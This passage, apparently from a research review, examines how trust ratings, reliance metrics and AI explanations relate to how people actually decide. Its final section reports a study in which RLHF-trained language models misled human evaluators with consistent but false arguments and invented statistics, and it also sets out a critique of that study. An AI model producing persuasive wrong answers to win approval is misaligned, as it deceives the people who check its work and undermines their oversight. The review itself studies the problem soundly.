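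For every case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The package accounted for only 6.4 percent of the variance in the trust ratings, which combined the first two sliders, and 0.2 percent of the variance in a 30-item trust questionnaire at the end. People's general disposition to trust automation, which the researchers measured before introducing the system, was a much better predictor. Each extra point on that five-point measure was associated with about 9 more points out of 100 on the final questionnaire. There was no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

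Ventura and colleagues interpret one result more optimistically. They calculated how far each person's ratings were from benchmarks such as the system's accuracy on that person's package. On average, the package accounted for about 31 percent of the variance in this distance for the trust ratings. They took this as a sign that participants had noticed how well the system performed, but the package can explain variance in distance even if nobody noticed. Suppose everyone rates every prediction at 70, and the system is right on 50, 70 and 90 percent of the cases in three packages. The distances are 20, 0 and 20, so the package explains all the variance.

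Learning about the system's weaknesses did not lower trust. People who learned how easily the predictions could change gave an average trust rating of 73, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. They may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty, but the study did not test why their ratings were higher.

The three slider ratings correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants hardly distinguished trust in a prediction from its estimated accuracy. This partly supports using trust ratings, because it suggests that participants were trying to rate how likely the system was to be right, though they had little information to judge by.

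### Changing only the explanation

If trust ratings follow reliability, an explanation that carries no information about the system should leave them unchanged. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, building on a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommends food, with real explanations, placebo explanations or none. The placebo explanations led to levels of trust similar to those for the real ones.

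The study is too small for similar results to rule out a real difference between groups. If each group had ten people, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most effects in this field. The experiment still supports including placebo explanations in larger studies, because comparing an explanation with no explanation can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of merely being given a reason.

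In the tweet study, random highlights never raised trust and sometimes lowered it, which seems to conflict with the placebo result. The results may differ because users can see that a highlighted "the" has nothing to do with whether a tweet is offensive, while an empty sentence can still sound like a reason. Attention may matter too. Papenmeier and colleagues recount that Langer's empty reasons stopped persuading people when the request was more demanding and they thought about it. Placebo explanations are therefore most likely to raise trust when users have little at stake, as in many online studies.

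An explanation can also make a system seem worse than it is. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that did or did not make sense to humans. Participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations made little sense, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

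Faithful explanations don't always make sense to people. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) points out that an explanation can be truthful without being meaningful, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them. A faithful heat map highlights the water, and users may conclude that the classifier is often wrong, even if it labels every photograph in the study correctly. Their doubt is reasonable for photographs of boats in car parks, but mistaken for the photographs in the study. An unfaithful heat map that highlighted the boat would probably earn higher trust ratings.

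### The bail study

The explanations in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) had high fidelity and still misled people. The paper first proves, using an example with two variables, that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead.

Let x₁ be a feature that users want a classifier to use and x₂ a feature that they object to. The values of x₁ follow a standard normal distribution, and x₂ = x₁ for every person in the data. The classifier B uses only x₂, and the explanation E uses only x₁:

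B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The fidelity of the explanation E to the classifier B is 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) is the probability that their outputs differ. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, one is at least 0 exactly when the other is, so the outputs never differ and fidelity is 1. But the explanation mentions only the feature that users want, while the classifier uses only the one they object to. Users who judge by the features they see will trust the classifier after reading the explanation and reject it after reading its actual rule.

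A person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 would expose the difference, because E gives 1 and B gives 0. The data contains no such person, so measuring fidelity on it can't reveal the problem. A researcher would have to change one feature while keeping the other fixed, then run the classifier again.

Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. Call a model acceptable if it includes the wanted features and leaves out the objectionable ones. Suppose that:

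- the best ordinary explanation disagrees with the classifier in 1 percent of cases
- the best acceptable classifier disagrees with the original in 2 percent
- restricting the explanation of that second classifier to acceptable features adds 1 percentage point of disagreement

The theorem adds these rates, counting the second one twice because the argument goes from the original classifier to the acceptable one and back. The total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 percent, so some acceptable-looking explanation of the original classifier must have a fidelity of at least 94 percent. Such misleading explanations are possible whenever the other features contain enough information to reconstruct the objectionable ones.

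To test whether such explanations fool people, the researchers surveyed 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions. The students saw 37 facts about defendants and chose which ones a classifier should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. They most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that was about 83 percent accurate and used race and gender but neither of the features the students most wanted.

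In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three explanations of it. They then decided whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
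| Explanation 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The classifier and its accuracy were the same in every row. Trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, and participants' written reasons confirmed this. The researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw the first or third explanation still trusted the model.

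The study had 41 people in four groups of about ten, so a single answer could change a group's percentage by about ten points. The 9.1 percent is probably one person in eleven. If the 88 percent is eight people in nine, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two figures are about 0 to 41 percent and about 52 to nearly 100 percent. They don't overlap, so the main contrast is convincing even though its size is uncertain. The difference between 70 and 88 percent could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that adding the wanted features helped.

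A more basic limit is that the experiment called the classifier untrustworthy because the participants themselves disapproved of the features it used. This standard is sensible if people are trusting the model not to use race, but less clearly so if they are trusting its results. The rules in the third explanation would treat 98.2 percent of defendants as the classifier does, so a court that adopted them would reproduce nearly all of the classifier's decisions, including any racial disparities. A student who objected to the classifier's effects would have almost as much reason to object to the rules. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can mislead people about how a model decides, but not that they misled anyone about how often it was right.

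Lakkaraju and Bastani also tried a remedy with six other students from the original group. These students could explore different explanations, for example by asking how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because the students could ask about the features that the misleading explanations left out.

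### When people lower their trust after errors

The best evidence that trust ratings follow reliability is that people lower them after a system fails. They did so with the tweet classifiers, the hiring algorithm, and the blatantly bad chatbot and self-driving car in the videos that Scharowski and colleagues used. These results are hard to explain if ratings measure only charm or polish. But the skin-lesion study shows that ratings don't always fall after failures, and comparing the experiments suggests what the effect depends on.

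For reported trust to follow reliability, users have to be able to tell when an output is wrong. In the tweet study, participants had recently labelled the same tweets themselves, and the researchers had kept only tweets on which all the original annotators agreed. In the hiring study, participants could check the estimate against the CV on the same page. The skin-lesion participants, however, had neither professional knowledge nor feedback. Forming an opinion before seeing the system's output may also help users notice errors, and Buçinca and colleagues found that requiring users to do so reduces over-reliance.

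The errors also have to be large enough to notice. Hunsicker and colleagues ran a pilot with estimates that were 20, 30 or 40 percent too low, and chose 40 percent for the main study so that people would notice. Even then, average trust fell by less than half a point on a five-point scale. The systems researchers compare may differ in accuracy by only a few percentage points, and these experiments give little reason to expect trust ratings to reflect a difference that small.

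People can also learn about a system's accuracy by being told its success rate, without judging each output. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large randomized experiments that examined both stated and observed accuracy. Reviewing research on this question, Ventura and colleagues conclude that observed accuracy often has the greater influence on both trust and reliance. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) notes that early impressions, formed before people understand a system properly, can also affect how accurate they think it is. Two people who see the same number of errors could therefore give different ratings if one sees them earlier.

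Finally, the fault has to show up in the outputs. Participants could learn that the bail classifier used race only from the rules or from an explanation that mentioned race. They saw no predictions, and the use of race would not have shown up as a wrong prediction anyway. Similarly, the X-ray system's reliance on a metal marker does not show up as wrong predictions as long as the system stays at the hospital that uses the marker.

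## Reliance and calibrated trust: how they are computed and whether ratings predict them

Researchers who ask participants how much they trust a system usually also want to know whether people will act on its outputs, and whether they will do so when the outputs are right. A study can measure this directly by counting the outputs people accept and reject. Researchers can convert these counts into a score in several ways, and their choice can determine which explanation method ranks highest.

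### Counting accepted and rejected outputs

The agreement rate is the share of all outputs that participants accept. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that they reject.

Suppose an AI answers yes or no on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them. Two groups use it with different explanations. Both groups accept 75 of the 80 right answers, but Group A accepts 15 of the 20 wrong ones and Group B accepts only 5. Both groups rate their trust in the AI at 5.6 out of 7.

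| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | Average rating | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Agreement rate | Accepted outputs / 100 | 90% | 80% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong outputs accepted / 20 | 75% | 25% |
| Under-reliance rate | Right outputs rejected / 80 | 6% | 6% |
| Correct final decisions | (Right accepted + wrong rejected) / 100 | 80% | 90% |

Group A accepts three times as many errors as group B, and its decisions are no more accurate than the AI's own. A team that measured trust by agreement would still prefer group A's explanations. The trust ratings don't distinguish the groups.

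Many papers report a rate of appropriate reliance, which is the share of outputs that people accept when right or reject when wrong. In a yes-or-no task, this equals the share of correct final decisions, and it can rise even if people get no better at spotting errors. With the AI in the example, someone who accepts half the outputs at random relies appropriately 50 percent of the time. If they start accepting every output, the rate rises to 80 percent.

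Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

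The over-reliance rate can also mislead. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. If all of an AI's errors are random and it is more accurate than its user, the user does best by accepting all of its advice, which gives her an over-reliance rate of 100 percent.

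When the answer is a number, such as a house price, researchers often use the weight of advice, which Scharowski and colleagues recommend treating as a measure of reliance rather than trust:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 200,000, receives advice of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has a weight of 0.5. Like the agreement rate, the weight measures how far people followed the advice but not whether they should have.

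### What people would have decided alone

A participant who accepts wrong advice from an AI may have been misled by it or may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. Schemmer and colleagues argue that researchers can tell which happened only if participants answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The two answers also give the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which participants abandon their first answer for the AI's.

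The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because the final answer then can't show whether the participant relied on the AI or on herself. They use the other four to calculate two rates, whose formulas *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. In words, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are:

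RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose groups A and B had answered before seeing the AI's answers, and each group was right on 60 of the 80 cases the AI got right and 15 of the 20 it got wrong. Suppose also that nobody changed an answer the AI agreed with.

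| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 25/35 = 71% | 15/35 = 43% |
| RAIR | 15/20 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% |
| RSR | 5/15 = 33% | 15/15 = 100% |

Group B still accepted five wrong outputs, but in all five cases its members had already made the same mistake. They never abandoned a right answer because of the AI, whereas group A abandoned ten.

Reporting both rates can reveal a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples raised RAIR by 0.3 to 32.9 percent compared with feature-based explanations (99 percent confidence interval), but lowered RSR by 1.0 to 24.6 percent compared with no explanation (95 percent confidence interval). The examples seem to have made people more willing to take advice whether it was right or wrong.

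*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews three ways of measuring appropriate reliance and finds little research on which of them is valid across domains. Readers comparing papers also have to check the terms, because different schemes can give the same behavior different names. A participant who corrects a wrong first answer by following correct advice shows "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

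### Relying too much, or on the wrong outputs

People can lose accuracy because they follow the AI too often or because they follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two losses in response to an apparent contradiction in the literature. Teams of people and AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Yet counts of individual decisions often show that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong outputs, which suggests that people rely on it too much.

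Their reliance level, γ, is the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from her own. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the better bet. The framework uses four scores:

- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always using the AI or always using the person, whichever is better
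- R, the benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's score
- Rᵐ is the ideal decision-maker's score if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did
- B is the real person's score

The difference between R and R₀ is the most that combining the two could add. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of it:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

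In the example, the AI alone gets 80 cases right and the participants alone get 75, so R₀ is 80. If each case contains enough information to show who is right whenever they disagree, the ideal decision-maker gets 95 right and misses only the five cases where both are wrong. She follows the AI in 20 of the 35 disagreements.

Group A followed the AI in 25 disagreements. At that rate, the ideal decision-maker would have to accept five wrong outputs, so Rᵐ is 90. Group A scored 80, which gives a reliance loss of 5/15, or 0.33, and a discrimination loss of 10/15, or 0.67. Group B followed the AI in 15 disagreements. At that rate, the ideal decision-maker would have to reject five correct outputs, so Rᵐ is again 90. Group B also scored 90, so its reliance loss is 0.33 and its discrimination loss is 0.

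To reduce its loss, Group B needs to follow the AI a little more often, and learning how accurate the AI is might be enough to bring that about. Group A mostly needs help telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which explanations are supposed to provide.

In this framework, over-reliance means following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. Group B therefore under-relies, even though it accepted a quarter of the wrong outputs. The framework weights errors by the loss they cause, so choosing the AI's answer when both answers were about equally likely to be right barely counts as a mistake. However, researchers have to estimate how well one can tell from a case whether the person or the AI is right, whereas the simpler rates only require counting.

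Guo and colleagues add that an explanation could not improve the ideal decision-maker's choices, because it only restates information from the case and the AI's answer, which she already has. Real users don't know how the AI behaves on each kind of case, so they may still learn something from an explanation. But it can only help them by reducing their two losses, and a trust rating doesn't measure either one.

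### Ratings that match accuracy on average

Researchers can also measure the calibration, resolution and specificity that Lee and See describe. If participants rate trust from 0 to 100, a simple measure of calibration is the gap between the rating and the percentage of correct outputs. Resolution can be measured simply as the change in trust divided by the change in accuracy. If trust rises only from 70 to 75 when accuracy rises from 60 to 95 percent, the resolution is 5/35, or about 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect correspondence. Measuring specificity requires separate ratings for different functions or moments.

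People's trust can be well calibrated on average even if they can't tell which outputs are wrong. Suppose two people rate how much they trust each of the 100 outputs in the example.

| Person | Average rating of the 80 right outputs | Average rating of the 20 wrong outputs | Average rating overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatima | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| George | 95 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is right 80 percent of the time, so both averages match its accuracy. George's ratings, unlike Fatima's, would help him decide which outputs to reject. A questionnaire at the end of the study would probably record the same trust for both.

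Comparing a questionnaire score with accuracy is even harder to justify, because points on a trust scale don't stand for percentages of correct outputs. Groups A and B rated their trust at 5.6 out of 7, and neither of two simple ways to convert that score to a percentage is correct. Dividing it by 7 gives 80 percent, which looks perfectly calibrated, while measuring how far it lies between 1, the bottom of the scale, and 7 gives 77 percent.

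### Higher trust in the explanations that hid errors

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ratings predict how well people decide. Participants judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI with 75 percent accuracy gave its own answer.

The AI came with two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals the AI had classed as similar. The other was closer to a rule and listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, from which its answer followed. Either could expose a mistake. The photographs might show that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the list might include avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

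The researchers kept data from 102 people. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw its answers without explanations, and 65 saw both kinds of explanation, each for half of the 24 meals. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a statement of trust in the AI.

| | Ingredient lists | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
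| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists than with the photographs, and 63 percent preferred the lists. But when the AI was wrong, they were also wrong more often with the lists. Because the task had only two answers, being wrong in these cases meant accepting the AI's output, which participants did 52 percent of the time with lists and 37 percent with photographs.

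Higher trust ratings did accompany better performance in another comparison. People who saw either kind of explanation reported more trust than those who saw only the AI's answers (3.56 against 3.17) and made more correct decisions (74 percent against 68 percent). Ratings and performance conflicted only when the researchers compared the two explanation methods and separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

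Whether the photographs are better overall depends on how often the AI errs. At 75 percent accuracy, the two methods led to similar overall performance, with no significant difference. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a more accurate AI, the lists would lead to better performance once its accuracy passed about 83 percent. That figure is rough, because the lists' 3-point advantage when the AI was right could be due to chance. The photographs would still be the better choice where accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

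Buçinca and colleagues also tested a proxy task, a simplified task that stands in for the real one. They told 183 other people the true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's answer from its explanation. These participants preferred the photographs, by 62 percent to 38, and trusted the AI more with them (3.55 against 3.40). Their predictions were 64 percent accurate with both kinds of explanation. A team that used only the proxy task would have been wrong about which explanations real users preferred and would have missed the difference in how those users handled errors.

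The researchers suspect that effort explains the reversal. Participants in the proxy task had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, so they favoured explanations that were easier to process. People making their own decisions can skip a demanding explanation and accept the answer, and may take the difficulty as a sign that the AI is competent. A small study in which 11 people thought aloud while making the real decisions fits this account. Talking made them attend to the explanations, and eight preferred the photographs.

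The researchers report that they repeated both online experiments and obtained the same main results. But they wrote the explanations for a simulated AI, so the study can't show whether faithful explanations of a real model would produce the same conflict.

### How closely ratings and reliance correlate

Buçinca and colleagues compared group averages, but other researchers have checked whether individuals who report more trust also rely more. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and judge from grades and other records whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right on 11 of the 15, and participants didn't learn which ones. Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction and again afterwards, and the other half saw the prediction straight away.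 About half of each group also saw an explanation highlighting the three most relevant facts.

Reported trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it accounted for about 6 percent of the variance in each. Spillner and colleagues note that researchers usually want correlations above 0.5 or 0.7 before they treat two variables as measures of the same thing.

The true link could be stronger, because 15 decisions give only a rough estimate of a person's willingness to agree. If every participant had had the same 73 percent chance of accepting each output, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.11 in their agreement rates, compared with the actual 0.125. This calculation ignores differences in difficulty between cases, but it suggests that much of the variation in agreement had little to do with participants' attitudes.

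A person can also agree with the AI often without trusting it, because she reaches the same answers on her own. Participants who said they knew less about the subject reported lower trust, but they relied on the AI about as much as the others.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a closer relationship. Participants' ratings of how much they relied on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for 18 percent of the variance, and at 0.26 with how often they used its explanations. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, as one would expect if they were checking for themselves.

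The procedure for measuring reliance can change it. In the student support study, participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction were more likely to accept wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times as high. An earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that answering first reduced over-reliance. The student support result rests on four wrong predictions, so it may not hold for other cases. But RAIR, RSR and the switch rate all require a first answer, so they may misrepresent how people behave when nobody asks them for one.

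In this study, whether explanations seemed to raise or lower trust also depended on when participants saw the AI's prediction. Among people who answered first, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who didn't, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without.

### Trusting the AI but not handing over the decision

Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure of behaviour in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*. They asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants first practised on five mushrooms with SHAP charts, and half the participants could manipulate the charts to see how the prediction changed. They then classified 20 more without charts or predictions. For each one, they could decide themselves or delegate the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. They earned 15 points for a correct decision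 and lost 10 or 25 for an error, depending on their group.

Participants delegated only 35 percent of the decisions, although by the end they generally reported a tendency to trust the AI. They were wrong 44.8 percent of the time when they decided for themselves, while the AI was wrong on about 20 percent of the decisions they gave it. At those rates, delegating would have earned about 6 more points per mushroom on average with the small penalty and about 10 more with the large one. Neither the interactive charts nor the size of the penalty significantly affected how often people delegated.

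Participants' delegation rates predicted their final trust ratings, but explained only about 1 percent of the variance that remained after the other factors. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that perceived and demonstrated trust are fundamentally different. The weak statistical link supports this conclusion better than the low delegation rate does, because agreeing with "I have a tendency to trust the model" doesn't imply any particular rate of delegation. Participants may also have delegated rarely because they wanted to do the task they had signed up for. Blind delegation is also an unusual form of reliance, because people can't use an explanation to judge the output.

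### Confidence scores that mislead

Many systems show a confidence level with each output, which should help users decide when to rely on them. In the 2026 conference paper *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when that confidence level is wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that solved half of them. Participants answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The label matched the AI's accuracy on eight puzzles (high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five.

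Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with fitting labels but by only 2 points on those with misleading labels. Misleading labels made people more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one and to reject advice that would have corrected them.

Participants rated how useful they found the AI's help on each puzzle, from 1 to 4. Usefulness is not the same as trust, but these ratings are a similar reason for caution. They averaged 2.48 with high confidence and 1.87 with low confidence, a gap of 0.61. The gap between fitting and misleading labels was only 0.12 (2.21 against 2.09). Participants' ratings therefore depended more on the confidence the AI displayed than on whether that confidence was justified. The puzzles came in a fixed order and differed between conditions, which may explain some of these gaps.

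### Whether people read the explanations

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that some participants didn't read the explanations, which therefore couldn't improve their judgement. The study used the same student support task with 283 people, who each answered before and after seeing the AI's prediction. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw highlighted facts, a bar chart or a text. Two of the four groups appear to be the same people as in the 2026 paper, so the papers are not independent evidence.

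In the study's second round, an explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent failed this check. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 percent of cases.

The hidden instruction probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers think they hid it too well, because they put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer and nobody had much reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Skipping an explanation that supports what one already believes is a sensible way to save time, but mistakes that the person and the AI share then go unnoticed.

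Reading for longer didn't clearly help either. Final decisions were right 75.1 percent of the time when participants took less than two seconds and 66.8 percent when they took more than twenty. Hard cases probably take longer, so this doesn't show that reading for longer does harm.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But participants with no experience of AI who saw text explanations switched 76.7 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong. The text seems to have persuaded them to switch without helping them judge whether the AI was right. The comparison with other formats is uncertain because the text and bar chart groups came from the second round, which used a different AI.

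If many participants barely read the explanations, a rise in trust may come from the mere presence of an explanation. This is another reason to include placebo explanations and to record how long participants look at each explanation.

### Trust as an attitude

A common reply to the weak correlations is that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so they need not match. Scharowski and colleagues support this by citing an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

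This reply is a sound defense of the questionnaires. People can trust a system without acting on that trust, so a correlation of 0.25 with agreement doesn't show that a trust scale fails to measure trust. Similarly, if a team reports only that people felt more confident in the system with its explanations, evidence about their decisions can't refute that. Such feelings can matter in practice, since Buçinca and colleagues allow that trust may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI at all.

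But a team that gives this reply can't also use higher trust ratings as evidence that people will rely on the system more, let alone more wisely. Ratings are weaker evidence about behaviour when attitude and behaviour are only loosely linked.

Even a strong correlation between trust ratings and reliance would not show that people who report more trust make better decisions. If people accepted more outputs as their trust rose, whether or not the outputs were right, trust ratings would predict the agreement rate very well, but over-reliance would also rise. For a rating to indicate better decisions, people who report more trust in a good system would have to be better at both accepting its right advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Correlations with agreement or switching rates can't establish this, because both rates count right and wrong outputs together.

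## Explanations written by language models

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to produce new text. ChatGPT, the best-known product built on one, usually gives reasons for its answers without being asked, so users must judge a system that writes its own explanations. LIME and SHAP compute their lists from how a model responds to changed inputs, so the lists depend at least partly on the model's behaviour. No comparable procedure ties a language model's written reasons to how it reached its answer.

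### Good reasons for wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to justify both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions. It produced a fluent paragraph every time. When participants saw these paragraphs without sources, they rated the justifications for right answers 5.52 out of 7 and those for wrong answers 5.51.

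A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers come with one more often than wrong answers do. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

odds that the answer is right after reading = odds before reading × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation / share of wrong answers with one)

Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, and gives a convincing explanation with 90 percent of its right answers and 85 percent of its wrong ones. Reading a convincing explanation should then raise a user's confidence in the answer only from 80 to 81 percent. If only 30 percent of the wrong answers came with one, her confidence should rise to 92 percent. A user who becomes much more confident in the first case has been persuaded by an explanation that is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

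### What users conclude from the text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much users learn from explanations written by language models. In its first experiment, 122 people each read answers and explanations for 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see.

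The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The internal confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while users scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about errors that their explanations didn't convey to users.

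Users also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent right and PaLM2 50 percent. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but users can't tell from a model's higher accuracy which of its answers are wrong.

A second experiment with 179 people varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses.

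Kim and colleagues tested whether people act on these explanations. Their 308 participants each answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's responses included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The percentages show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
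|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. When participants saw neither, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. The experiment therefore shows how explanations affect agreement when users' intuition favours the wrong answer, which it won't for every question.

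At Theta's accuracy of 50 percent, sources alone led to the most correct answers. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, adding an explanation to the sources would give better results once the system was right more than about 57 percent of the time. Most systems in use should exceed that accuracy on ordinary questions, but the explanations would still make users more likely to accept the remaining errors.

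### Training on human approval

Developers commonly refine language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher. Since people approve of answers that look right, this training can reward convincing answers as well as correct ones.

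In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how well people could judge the output of two small language models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, using the passage and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a model's program was correct, and could run tests on it.

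Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved a larger share of their wrong outputs. On the reading questions, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent when the reward came from a model of people's judgements of similar arguments, and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent when it came from a model of general preferences between chatbots. Approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The programming reward only simulated human approval by checking whether a program passed two simple tests.

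Changes in the arguments may explain why evaluators found the trained model harder to judge. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence in them more convincing. One evaluator cited an argument's made-up statistics as a reason to agree with it.

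Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the training set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The models that supplied the reward did not receive the passages. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward could depend only on how plausible an argument sounded.

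They repeated the training with full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes, using the reward based on general preferences. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer language model but went back to shortened passages and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they do not dispute that training on approval can teach models to mislead.

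Wen and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training makes models more misleading. They do show that training can lead people to accept many more wrong answers when the judge that assigns the reward can't check the facts.

### Visible reasoning steps

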